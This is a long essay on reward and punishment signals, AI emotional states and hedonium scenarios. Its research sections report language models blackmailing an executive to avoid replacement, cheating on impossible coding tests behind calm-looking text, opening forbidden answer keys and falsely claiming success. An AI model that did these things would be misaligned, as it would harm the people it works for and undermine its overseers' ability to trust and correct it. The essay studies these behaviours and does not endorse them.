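The worked budget left out the harm that can follow when numbing removes a warning. At a yield of 2, numbing the ten people scored only 10 points more than ignoring them. If each numbed person later has an accident that takes more than half a unit of resources to put right, numbing scores less than ignoring.

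### Rewards that are too high

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that mistakenly setting a reward too high harms an agent more than setting it too low. An agent that gets too little reward for a good action will avoid it, which does little harm as long as there is a reasonable alternative. But the agent will seek out a bad action if the reward for it is too high, however rare that action was at first.

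Suppose an agent's best action is worth 10 and its second best 9.9, and the reward signal is wrong by 20 points about one action. If the signal scores the best action at −10, the agent takes the second best and loses 0.1 each time. If it instead scores an action worth −5 at 15, the agent takes that action and loses 15 each time.

Christiano applies this to evolution. If animals could get a pleasure without doing anything that helped them survive or reproduce, that reward would be set too high, so natural selection favoured defences such as boredom and a dislike of meaningless pleasures. Excessive pain is a much less serious error, since the animal avoids the injury either way. On this view, boredom protects animals against a natural form of wireheading, and an agent that abolished it to make people happier would remove that protection. People might then settle on whichever pleasure was easiest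 to repeat.

Critics replied that the comparison depends on what else the agent can do. If the best action is worth 10 and every other action is worth 0, an agent that wrongly scores the best one at −10 will choose another and get 10 points less. Christiano allows for this by assuming that errors are rare and don't affect the only route to a good outcome. But where few actions bring large gains and many bring small losses, a pessimistic agent would often miss the large gains.

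It also matters whether the error is in the reward or in the agent's expectations. Pessimistic errors in expectations can last longer than optimistic ones, because an agent that expects too little of an action may never try it and so never find out that it was wrong, while one that expects too much tries it, is disappointed and stops. Christiano's argument concerns errors in the reward itself, which experience can't correct because the agent learns from the reward.

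Another objection is that extreme pain is a poor warning because it can leave an animal unable to act. One reply is that animals injured badly enough to feel such pain seldom survived anyway, so natural selection had little chance to limit it. The original argument is also largely untested as an account of how pain and boredom evolved. Whether it implies that pleasure can never be as intense as pain is a separate question.

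### How dissatisfaction helps an agent learn

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether dissatisfaction is useful by simulating agents that looked for food on a grid of 49 squares. An agent gained 1 point for each step on the food square, lost 1 for stepping on poison, and got 0 for an empty square. Every agent's success was measured by its total points, but the agents learned from different signals. One learned from the points alone, a second from the points minus what it had expected from that move, and a third from the points minus a fixed aspiration. With an aspiration of 0.9, the third agent's signal is −0.9 for an empty square and +0.1 for food. Dubey and colleagues treat this signal as the agent's happiness.

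The table gives the average number of points that the best agent of each kind collected.

| Environment | Points only | Minus expectation | Minus aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, and the agent may stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 |

When the food moved, an agent with both an expectation and an aspiration did better still, with 2,846 points.

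Dubey and colleagues explain the advantage with a row of four squares that has food in the last one. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 gets −0.95 in the first square, so it tries the second, which it still values at 0. It gets −0.95 there too, and moves on until it reaches the food. An agent that learns only from points gets 0 in each empty square, so it has no reason to prefer a new square to one it has already visited, and finds the food by chance. When the food moves away, the agent with the aspiration quickly lowers the value it gives the old location. The other agent values that square so highly by then that it keeps returning.

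More dissatisfaction isn't always better. If the aspiration is too high, every square looks terrible and the agent settles for a poor strategy. If it is −0.1, an empty square feels like +0.1, and the agent will most likely never find the food. The agents that collected the most points tended to be moderately unhappy. When several options were nearly equal, these agents stayed dissatisfied without doing any better.

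The comparison is a little unfair to the agent that learns only from points, because it had no other incentive to explore. Dubey and colleagues mention two that it could have had, a bonus for novelty and optimistic starting estimates. Optimistic estimates can reproduce the effect of an aspiration exactly. Their agents use Q-learning, in which each move has an estimated value Q. After each move, the agent adjusts Q by a fraction of the surprise

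δ = r + γ max Q(next) − Q,

where r is the reward, max Q(next) is the value of the best move from the new square, and γ is the discount on the future. Subtracting an aspiration ρ from every reward has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and raising every starting estimate by ρ/(1 − γ). With an aspiration of 0.95 and a γ of 0.9, the starting estimate is 9.5. That is nearly as much as food for ever, which is worth 10. The optimistic agent never gets a negative reward in an empty square. It expects almost perfect conditions everywhere, finds nothing, and moves on.

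These two agents make the same choices and have the same surprises. Daswani and Leike define happiness as the size of the surprise, so by their definition the agents are equally happy at every step. The simulations therefore show that an agent benefits from disappointment, but not that it needs negative rewards.

There is some evidence that human happiness works similarly. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, gave people a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability, and only the probability was worth learning. Their happiness from moment to moment depended on how far they had misjudged the probability, not on whether the reward was larger or smaller than expected, although that did affect their choices.

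### A separate memory for punishment

Most learning programs code a punishment as a negative reward and add it to the other rewards, so a later gain can cancel an earlier injury. Animals seem to have a partly separate system for punishment. In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour ask whether this separation has any advantage, and propose an algorithm called MaxPain that keeps reward and punishment apart.

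Ordinary Q-learning values a position by the best move available from it. Suppose a robot can reach a charger worth 10 by a short path beside some stairs, where a wrong step carries a penalty of 20, or by a longer path worth 9. The best move beside the stairs is a safe one, so the robot values the short path at 10 and takes it. But a learning robot sometimes explores by moving at random, and a random move could send it down the stairs. The MaxPain algorithm also learns the worst punishment that each position could lead to, and combines this with the ordinary value when it chooses a move. If the punishment has a weight of 0.1, the short path scores 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8, and the robot takes the longer one. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later versions that use deep neural networks, including one that controls robot navigation.

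Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the advantage with a related model in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*. Their simulated agent had to cross a grid to a goal worth 1 point, and lost 0.1 on each painful square. One part of the agent learned from both rewards and punishments, while a second part, its fear, learned only from punishments and pushed it to withdraw. With a weight of 0.5 on fear, the agent accumulated less pain over 1,000 attempts than with lower weights, but took more steps to reach the goal. With a weight of 0.9, it lost track of the goal and did worse on both measures.

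The best compromise was an agent whose fear depended on its uncertainty. It was almost as safe as the agent with a constant weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its fear weakened as it learned, and settled at a weight of about 0.42 because one move in ten still went wrong at random. Too much constant fear also stopped agents from learning about good outcomes. In a maze with a reward of 0.1 on one side and 1 on the other, behind squares with a penalty of at least 0.5, a more fearful agent learned less about the larger reward. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that very high constant fear could model harmful anxiety.

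Mahajan and colleagues then tested 28 people in virtual reality. Participants had to touch a jellyfish or pull their hand back, and the wrong choice was more likely to cause pain. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the choice made no difference in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, the correct choice prevented the pain 80% of the time. A model with flexible fear described people's choices and reaction times well, though the researchers present this only as a basic test.

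A warning signal can also be badly designed. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) found in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* that a signal modelled on the detection of bodily damage helped a robot learn, with smaller errors and shorter sequences of movements. But they also found evidence that punishment, as programmers typically use it, may worsen learning in every relevant respect.

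### Could weaker pleasure replace pain?

The philosopher David Pearce proposes that people use biotechnology to abolish suffering and live on "gradients of bliss". They would still feel better at some times than at others, but even their worst moments would be pleasant. Someone who touched a hot stove would pull their hand away because their well-being dropped sharply. If this worked, an agent could eliminate N without losing the warnings it provides.

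The two equivalent agents on the grid seem to support Pearce, because one explores just as well without the negative rewards. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik gives reasons to doubt that the same approach would remove pain. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Len Schubert, who imagines a robot that learns only from pleasure. If the robot enjoys looking after an injured leg, it will try to get injured. If it enjoys narrowly avoiding injury, it will look for danger. If it is happier the safer it feels, it may neglect an accidental injury.

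The designer could instead raise every feeling by the same amount, so that an injury feels only mildly pleasant and health feels wonderful. But if the robot's behaviour stays the same, it will still yell for help when it is hurt, and Schubert concludes that its pain hasn't gone away. Tomasik agrees because he is a functionalist. He thinks a mental state is defined by what it does, so raising the numbers without changing the behaviour leaves the pain as it was. Someone who thinks pain is a particular feeling, separate from its effects, could say that the robot's experience has improved.

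Tomasik also suggests why evolution produced both pleasure and pain. To keep an animal away from fire, it is simpler to make fire painful than to make everything else more pleasant. Yew-Kwang Ng claims that emotions take energy. If so, brains save energy by keeping most ordinary experiences close to neutral. Separate systems for good and bad events would make this easier, since a single system would have to stay fairly active all the time so that its activity could fall when something bad happened. These are reasons why evolution might not have produced gradients of bliss, but they are weaker evidence about what engineers could build.

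Tomasik also suggests that a positive state may be one in which things are good enough to carry on, and a negative state one that calls for a change. This would be a bigger problem for Pearce, because any signal that reliably made someone stop what they were doing would then be negative, wherever the designer set the zero point. Tomasik isn't satisfied with this account, because a patient at the dentist may choose to carry on and still be in pain.

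He concludes that a working civilisation probably can't eliminate pain completely, because some of its systems will have to respond to bad news much as animals in pain do. But he thinks it could greatly reduce suffering. People whose normal mood is unusually good can hold jobs and take part in society, and a teacher can get pupils to work by being entertaining instead of threatening to fail them. So even if Pearce's full proposal is impossible, an agent could remove much pain before it faced Schubert's problem.

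### Calming a distressed model

Researchers can test what happens when they suppress something like a negative state in a language model. Google's Gemma models are convenient subjects because they express a lot of distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles, factual questions and ordinary requests, and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Some of the puzzles had no solution. Another model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10.

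The largest Gemma model's average score rose from 1.5 in its first reply to 5.5 in its eighth. More than 70% of these long conversations included a score of 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's most extreme replies broke down into capital letters and rows of sad faces. Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma was about as prone to distress as two rival models. That training made Gemma more prone to it and the rivals less so, which suggests that Gemma's distress didn't come simply from reading about human distress.

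Soligo and colleagues first tried to reassure Gemma by telling it that it was naturally calm, and that finding a solution and proving there wasn't one were "both wins". In conversations with three replies, this reduced average frustration from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of the replies still scored 5 or higher. The researchers then kept the calmest replies, paired 280 frustrated replies with calm replies to the same puzzles, and used preference training to make calm replies more likely. Across all the tests, the share of replies that scored 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3%. Training the model to imitate 650 calm replies had not worked.

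Gemma did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding. But none of these tests measures whether a model notices its own mistakes, which frustration might help it do. The training also did little to help the model recover once it was upset. When Soligo and colleagues had it continue a reply that was already extremely frustrated, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or higher.

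### Calmer models that miss errors

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether a calmer Gemma still corrects mistakes. They compared conversations in which someone rejected the model's answers with similar ones in which nobody did. On ordinary requests, four rejections raised its frustration by 4.25 points out of 10.

Rejection also made the model more likely to break rules. In new scenarios, the model could open a forbidden answer key, claim that it had solved an impossible puzzle, agree with something false, or quit. It did one of these things in 65% of cases after seven rejections and in 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from opening the answer key, which rose by 38 percentage points. Here the negative state seems to have done harm as well as good. It may signal that an approach is failing, but it can also accompany a search for shortcuts.

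Jhaveri and colleagues then trained several versions of the model to be less frustrated. Training it to have a joyful persona reduced the rise in frustration by 2.11 points, but the share of planted errors it caught fell from 40.5% to 24.5%. They trained another version on 6,000 of the model's own correct arithmetic solutions, narrated calmly, and 1,500 examples in which it found and fixed a planted error. This reduced the rise in frustration by 1.78 points and slightly improved the model's ability to repair errors.

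Neutral solutions with the same error practice reduced frustration by 1.20 points, and calm solutions without the practice reduced it by 1.18, so a calm tone wasn't essential. The practice, rather than the calm tone, preserved the model's ability to correct mistakes. Another version learned from invented documents that presented failure more favourably.

The table shows how each version differed from the original model, in percentage points. In the misbehaviour tests, every version continued the same conversations, which the original model had written. The last column shows the change in how much rejection increased misbehaviour. Only the last two figures in that column are clearly different from zero.

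| Training | Errors repaired | Misbehaviour after seven rejections | Extra misbehaviour due to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions with error practice | +3.3 to +5.5 | −18.5 | −3.8 |
| Neutral solutions with error practice | about 0 | −16.3 | +2.0 |
| Calm solutions only | −2.0 to −3.2 | −11.7 | +2.6 |
| Joyful persona | −5.2 | −29.2 | −12.5 |
| Documents about failure | −22.7 | −39.1 | −18.7 |

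The two versions that were worst at repairing errors also misbehaved least. The joyful version misbehaved about 11 fewer times per 100 opportunities than the calm version with error practice, but it left about 9 to 11 more of every 100 errors unrepaired. A developer might prefer the joyful version for a system with access to secret files, and the calm version for one that checks engineering calculations.

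The version trained on documents about failure flagged 21% of correct solutions as wrong, compared with 10% for the original model, so it had become worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones rather than less inclined to check. This doesn't fit one possible explanation, that a model less troubled by failure is less tempted to cheat but also has less reason to check its work. The two harmful methods may have caused different kinds of damage.

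The evidence also comes from only one model, and Jhaveri and colleagues trained the joyful and documents-only versions just once each. The trained versions misbehaved less after neutral replies too, so most of the improvement wasn't specific to rejection. When the researchers steered the original model towards desperation, it misbehaved slightly less, by about the same amount as under a random vector. They say the steering was weak, so this result is poor evidence against a causal role for desperation.

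They recommend keeping a model's states within a range where it behaves well, rather than making it as happy as possible or removing its welfare-like states altogether. Such states may help a model decide when to persist, change its approach or give up, and they help people predict what it will do. They also recommend testing models after a series of failures, because most tests use a fresh copy that hasn't failed at anything.

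### Desperation, nervousness and warmth

Stronger steering has produced larger effects in another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its activations to make a vector for each emotion. The vectors were active in situations where a person might feel the corresponding emotion. For instance, the anger vector was active when the model considered a request to make a game more addictive for young people on low incomes, which it then refused.

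In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used the affair to blackmail him in 22% of trials. The released version recognised the scenario as a test too often for its results to be useful. Steering the early version towards desperation raised the rate to 72%, and steering it away from calm raised the rate to 66%. Steering by the same amount away from desperation or towards calm reduced the rate to zero.

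Steering the model towards desperation also made it cheat more on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 70% of the time when Sofroniew and colleagues steered it strongly towards desperation, and about 5% of the time when they steered it equally strongly away. On one of the tasks, adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast, the model cheated 30% of the time without steering, 100% with moderate steering towards desperation, and 0% with moderate steering away from it.

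Steering the model away from nervousness also made blackmail more common, which is a reason not to simply remove negative states, even though these results seem to favour it. The unsteered model typically had some moral reservations even when it went ahead with the threat. With its nervousness suppressed, it showed few and confidently argued that blackmail was ethically justified. Steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the emotion is positive or negative.

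Steering the model towards happy, loving or calm states made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from them made it harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and had become afraid to paint disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested that the user was remembering the coincidences and forgetting the misses. When steered towards "loving", it told the user not to fear their gift and to paint joy and healing instead.

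Sofroniew and colleagues therefore recommend a balanced set of emotions, like that of a trusted adviser who can disagree warmly. They warn that a model whose negative emotions were all suppressed might fail to recognise or respond to concerning situations. An agent that maximised positive states in a model would have no reason to stop at this balance unless the errors and flattery also lowered its score.

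### Hidden distress

When desperation made Sonnet 4.5 cheat, its writing could remain calm. In the example that Sofroniew and colleagues give, the model reasons methodically about the list of numbers, then writes a program that checks only ten of them before applying a shortcut. Someone who read only the text would have no warning of this kind of cheating. Steering the model away from calm did leave traces in the text, including capital letters and an open question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

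Sofroniew and colleagues caution against punishing a model for expressing negative emotions, because the training may leave the emotion's internal representation in place and teach the model to conceal it. They add that a model which learns to conceal one thing may become more secretive or dishonest in general. They base this prediction on other cases in which narrow training had broad effects, and did not test it directly.

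Sofroniew and colleagues did find vectors for emotions that a situation implies but a speaker doesn't express. When users insulted the model, it replied calmly, and the vector for unexpressed anger was active while the ordinary anger vector was not. The researchers think these vectors represent the act of not showing an emotion, as when a novelist writes a character who is keeping their temper. Steering with such vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, which suggests that the model wasn't secretly angry, since hidden anger would probably have had some effect.

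There is evidence that training reduced more than Gemma's expression of distress. Soligo and colleagues found that retraining only the later layers, which are closer to the output, didn't reduce distress much, while retraining a few layers near the middle worked almost as well as retraining all of them. Signs of negative emotion in the middle layers also fell, even when the model was reading very frustrated replies. Jhaveri and colleagues' retrained models also had lower internal readings of frustration and desperation than the original when continuing the same conversations.

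Soligo and colleagues doubt that this result will hold for stronger models. Gemma's incoherent breakdowns suggest it can't control what it shows, while a more capable model might hide its anger at a user and act on it later. They are especially worried about training that removes emotion from a model's written reasoning, because developers use that reasoning to monitor the model.

An agent that wants fewer signs of distress can act on the cause, the state or the expression, as the doctor can with the broken ankle. For Gemma, acting on the cause could mean giving it solvable puzzles or accepting "this is impossible" as an answer. Acting on the state could mean using the calm solutions with error practice. Acting on the expression could mean penalising every apology and sad face. As in the complaints example, a score based on the model's words favours whichever of these takes the fewest resources.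 Internal readings are a better check, but they become another proxy if developers train the model to lower them.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it especially wants to avoid Claude systematically suppressing or masking its internal states, including negative ones. It also expects Claude to moderate what it expresses, as a good professional would. These aims are compatible if the state remains visible somewhere. A nurse can stay calm in front of a frightened patient and tell a supervisor afterwards that the ward is unsafe. Similarly, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a model could mention emotional considerations in its reasoning when they are relevant, and that a monitor could alert a person when the model's desperation or anger is unusually strong.

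## What world would a successful maximiser of pleasure build?

Suppose a designer specifies the net-total objective, P − N, as intended, and the agent measures both sums accurately, does not tamper with its sensors, and can rebuild everything within its reach. The agent would probably replace people with hedonium, matter optimised for pleasure.

### From people to hedonium

The reasoning has five steps:

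1. Only P − N counts. A friendship, a discovery or a human life adds to the score through the good and bad feelings it produces, and in no other way.
2. Energy and matter are limited, so the agent ranks their uses by how much each unit yields, as in the worked budget.
3. People yield little. A human body runs on about 100 watts, most of which goes on jobs like keeping warm and digesting food.
4. Some arrangement of matter yields more than any other. If its yield doesn't fall as the agent builds more of it, every unit of energy should go there.
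5. People's bodies, and the land and sunlight that feed them, are matter and energy too.

Suppose a happy person produces 1 unit of pleasure a day, and hedonium produces 1,000 from the same energy. Replacing the person with hedonium gains 999 units a day, while a drug that makes the person ten times happier gains only 9. The agent therefore has no reason to settle for wireheading people.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) suggests that a pleasure-maximising agent could design minds without memory, perception or language, simulating little more than their reward circuitry. It could also simulate that circuitry coarsely, look up common calculations in a table instead of repeating them, and let many minds share most of their machinery. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes the result as a universe of identical copies of the smallest possible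 mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. If the objective counts only human pleasure, people might survive, but the agent could alter their brains so that lying still on the ground gave them the greatest possible pleasure.

The copies are identical because any second design would yield less than the best one. The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) calls this the Monoculture Problem in *The Saturation View*, and shows that most other objectives share it. Suppose three people have very different lives, at welfare levels of 10, 9 and 8. Raising the second and third to 10 makes the world better. If only welfare levels matter, a world with three copies of the first person is equally good, since everyone in it is also at 10. The three copies are therefore better than the original three people. Maximising average welfare, or welfare above a critical level, leads to the same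 result because both steps still hold.

Hedonium contains no suffering, because suffering would use energy and lower the score. N would therefore fall close to zero, but only because the agent had removed the beings that could suffer. Some suffering might remain in the machines that gather energy and make repairs if it made them productive enough, as with the miserable workers in the earlier example.

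### The Milky Way preserve

Sparing people would take very little energy. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, roughly one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. Bostrom suggests a compromise along these lines, which the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) discusses in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*.

Bostrom imagines an AI that does whatever is morally right, in a universe where hedonistic utilitarianism is true. He thinks a likely consequence is that "we all die". He would prefer to set aside a small preserve, say the Milky Way, where people, other animals and their descendants could flourish for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still become hedonium. Bostrom concedes that someone who prefers this doesn't give morality absolute priority, but thinks the preference is "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

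Häggström doubts that the preserve can be justified by how small a fraction of the total value it would lose. He argues that the decision affects only the Milky Way, so other galaxies are irrelevant to whether it is right. Within the Milky Way, Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that choice would be far worse than any immoral act in human history. Häggström compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than 7 billion people are still alive. He nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and admits that the argument from fractions might persuade him if he had to choose. Häggström (2021) later calls the proposal "an astonishing compromise".

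The fraction does matter to someone who is unsure which moral view is right. Suppose they give equal probability to hedonistic utilitarianism and to a view on which only humanity's survival matters, and measure each loss as a share of the most value possible under that view. Keeping the preserve then forgoes about one part in a hundred billion of the value possible under hedonistic utilitarianism, while full conversion loses all the value possible under the other view. But if they measure both losses in happy lives, the 10⁴⁵ beings again outweigh humanity's survival. The net-total agent is certain of its moral view and counts every unit of pleasure equally, so it would convert the Milky Way as well.

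A similar idea appears on HedWeb, the website of David Pearce, who proposed the gradients of bliss. Sentient beings would keep a region around our own group of galaxies, and a vast expanse of hedonium would lie beyond it. Negative utilitarians could accept this or many other outcomes, as long as nobody created any more experience below zero.

### Does pleasure take more energy than pain?

The opposite of hedonium is dolorium, matter arranged to produce the most pain per unit of energy. A net-total agent would not build it for its own sake, but other agents might, out of cruelty or to carry out a threat. Whether the future is good on balance then depends on how much hedonium and dolorium exist and how efficiently each produces pleasure or pain.

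In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) uses H for the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D for the pain that dolorium yields per joule. Suppose a civilisation spends 3% of its energy on hedonium and 1% on dolorium. It produces three times as much pleasure as pain if H and D are equal, but if D is five times H, pain exceeds pleasure by five to three.

Shulman expects H and D to be equal, even though the worst pains people experience seem stronger than the best pleasures. He attributes that difference to evolution. A fatal injury reduces an animal's number of offspring far more than a single act of sex increases it, so pain needs to be the stronger motive. Hedonium and dolorium don't have to keep an animal alive, so their designers can set either feeling to its maximum. If a feeling needs links to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, pleasure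 and pain need them equally. Shulman concludes that even weak benevolence might be enough to make the future good by a hedonist's standards.

A commenter, Gwern, objected that pain is easier to produce than pleasure, since stimulating a nerve in the skin is enough to cause terrible pain. Far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so there may also be more ways to suffer than to feel good. Shulman answered that evolution made pain easier to trigger because damage happens at a particular place where a nerve can detect it, while the things that are good for an animal are harder to identify. Evolution also attached pain to malfunction, which an engineer would not have to do. A later comment argued that minds with accurate information about the world would need the world to go well before they could be satisfied. That may be true of people, but hedonium needs no information about the world.

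Knutsson (2017) objects instead that Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources and effort needed to design the hardware. Even if H equals D, hardware for pain may be easier to design. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of resources to design hedonium and 10 to design dolorium. The difference would hardly matter to an agent with billions of units, but someone with 500 could build only dolorium. The objection therefore matters more for small groups with bad intentions than for an agent rebuilding galaxies.

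Knutsson mainly objects that nobody has defined the units. He compares the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which has no answer until someone says what a unit of each is. One candidate unit is the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure or pain, but a machine built to produce as many of these differences as possible might not seem to suffer badly. Knutsson also points out that H and D measure totals per joule, not intensity, so they could be equal even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure.

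Evolutionary competition might also return, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection”* argues that intense suffering may remain useful to future beings if they compete as animals have done. It adds that Shulman never justifies his assumption of symmetry. If Schopenhauer was right that no state is better than neutral, H is zero and hedonium is impossible. Häggström writes that if every life contained more suffering than pleasure, the highest possible total would be zero, and the net-total agent would try to exterminate all sentient beings.

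### The case for hedonium

Some people would welcome a universe of hedonium. They think a life is good because of how it feels, and that people value love, discovery and freedom because these usually make life feel better. On this view, people object to hedonium out of a habit that no longer fits the facts, just as someone who has only ever seen one-dollar bills may still choose the bigger pile of money when the smaller one is made of hundreds.

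Defenders explain the attachment to human beings in the same way. They argue that being human can't be essential, because if humanity evolved over a million years into a happier species, few people would say that its members didn't matter. Most people also value variety, and would rather spend five seconds at a beach and five at a waterfall than ten at the beach, even when told that every second is equally pleasant. Defenders reply that these people may be imagining extra pleasure from the change of scene, which the example has already counted.

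Ordinary life may also fall far short of the best possible experience. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), one of the "Better Futures" essays by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cites Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. If ten seconds of it are worth ten ordinary years, each second is about 30 million times as good as an ordinary one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect exaggeration, but they also mention a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

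Much of this case depends on what "feels better" means. Some defenders define a moment's valence by how much someone would prefer to live it again. By that definition, the moment with the highest valence is almost automatically the most preferable, but it doesn't follow that a simulated reward circuit would have the highest valence. Someone's preferences between moments also don't determine which whole life they would choose.

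### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument that people want more than pleasant feelings. In his 1989 version, the machine can give someone any experiences they like for the rest of their life, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. They forget having plugged in. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others. If only feelings mattered to how well a life goes, everyone should accept.

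The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports how people answered several versions of the question.

| Choice | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plug into Nozick's original machine, or stay in reality | 84% stay |
| The same choice in a shorter wording | 71% stay |
| Take a pill that gives the pleasure without altering what one perceives | 53% accept |
| Already in the machine: remain, or leave for reality | 13% leave |
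| Choose for a stranger who has spent half their life in the machine | 55% choose the machine |
| Choose for a stranger between two equally pleasant lives, one real and one in the machine | over 90% choose reality |

Philosophers long treated the first result as close to a refutation of hedonism. The fourth suggests that many people prefer to stay where they are. De Brigard (2025), whose earlier study produced the fourth result, argues that this status quo bias and an aversion to risk may explain why people refuse the machine. However, the 13% figure comes from people who were asked to imagine that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, which is itself a good reason to stay in the machine. The last result is also weak, because the survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good.

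Many people also ignored the terms of the experiment. In the survey where 84% refused, about a third of those who refused gave reasons the story had ruled out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to their families. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, argue that such moral concerns also distort comparisons between equally pleasant lives. A real life does some good for others, so people may judge it morally better and wrongly conclude that it is better for the person living it.

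In another hedonist reply, Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. On his view, people who refuse the experience machine act on a desire that itself aims at pleasure. The encyclopedia objects that this relies on unproven unconscious desires, but accepts that people may partly be avoiding the immediate distress of plugging in.

These replies weaken the argument against hedonism, but they give less support to hedonium. Someone who enters the machine survives and has the experience of climbing mountains, making friends and falling in love. Hedonium would not include even the illusion of such a life. A person could consistently choose to enter the machine and still object to being replaced by a simulated reward circuit.

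### Pleasure without happy lives

The future with the most pleasure might contain no lives, although utilitarians often describe the best future as one with an enormous number of happy ones. At present, pleasure occurs in lives because only people and other animals can feel it. An agent that could produce any experience directly might take the moment when someone hears "yes" to a marriage proposal and repeat it forever, without needing to simulate the years that led up to it.

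The agent would probably leave out companionship as well. If a hundred simulated people all know one another, they need 100 × 99 = 9,900 mental models of other people, while a hundred solitary minds need none. Unless friendship adds enough pleasure to make up for the computation those models use, the agent gets more pleasure from solitary minds.

A hedonist might reply that pleasure requires consciousness, which may require memory, plans and a sense of oneself over time. Hedonium would then have to be more like a life. But anyone reassured by this seems to value memory, plans and a sense of self already, and maximising pleasure would protect them only if this theory of consciousness is true. The designer could instead count only pleasure that occurs within a life. This would exclude endless pleasure that isn't part of any life, but it would also raise the question of what makes a life important,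 and the answer may be something other than pleasure.

### The complexity of human values

Yudkowsky, who warned about the molecular smiley-faces, argues that people value many things and that leaving out one of them could ruin the future. In *Value is Fragile*, which MacAskill quotes in a reply to his critics, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all of human morality but no equivalent of boredom, so it spends the rest of time replaying a single optimised experience. The researcher Katja Grace responded that it doesn't seem hard to specify something much better. She may be right about this missing value, but designers would also have to anticipate other omissions.

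Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie" that enforces whatever moral theory people give it, literally and without exception, throughout the universe. They think every existing theory would have results that people don't want. A genie that maximised the satisfaction of desires, for example, might rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. They take people's dislike of a pleasure-filled universe as a sign that people value more than pleasure.

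A hedonist can accept that people value many things but deny that all of them are good in themselves. Variety, for instance, prevents boredom and helps people discover what they enjoy, but hedonium never gets bored and has nothing left to discover. MacAskill replies that most people, if offered a very long life, would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the single best one, even if they were sure never to be bored. He grants that some people prefer the repetition and that his argument probably won't persuade them. Elliott Thornley objects that moving from a world of identical blissful people to a varied one makes someone worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill accepts this, and thinks anyone who believes that art or nature has value of its own must accept it too.

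MacAskill proposes the Saturation View, under which each additional experience of a similar kind adds less value. In a simplified version, x units of one type of pleasure are worth x / (x + 1). Nine units of a single type are worth 0.9, while one unit each of nine different types is worth 4.5 in total. An agent with this objective would have reason to keep many kinds of mind.

If the same formula applies to suffering, however, the agent gives little weight to adding more of a kind that is already common. When 99 units of one kind of suffering exist, another unit lowers the score by only about 0.0001. A new type of pleasure at a level of just 0.001 raises the score by about 0.001, so the agent would add the whole unit of suffering to get this barely noticeable pleasure. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards highly negative worlds as the strongest argument against his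 view. But if there is no limit on how much suffering can lower the score, enough barely negative lives can outweigh any amount of bliss.

### The people who would die

Most people would object to hedonium even if it had all the variety they could want, because everyone alive would have to die to make room for it. The net-total agent counts a death only as lost pleasure, which hedonium replaces many times over. It gives no weight to people's plans, their attachment to one another or, as in the worked budget, their consent. (Defenders of negative utilitarianism bring up this replacement when critics say that their own view would end the world.)

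A hedonist can answer that sparing people also has victims, the far more numerous happy minds that would never exist. Much of the disagreement is about whether a mind that never exists loses anything. If it loses nothing, these minds are not victims, and killing people for their sake is indefensible. If its absence is as bad as the loss of an existing life, the preserve looks like an enormous act of selfishness, as Häggström argues. The agent's objective counts the two as equally bad.

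### How much of the possible value would a future capture?

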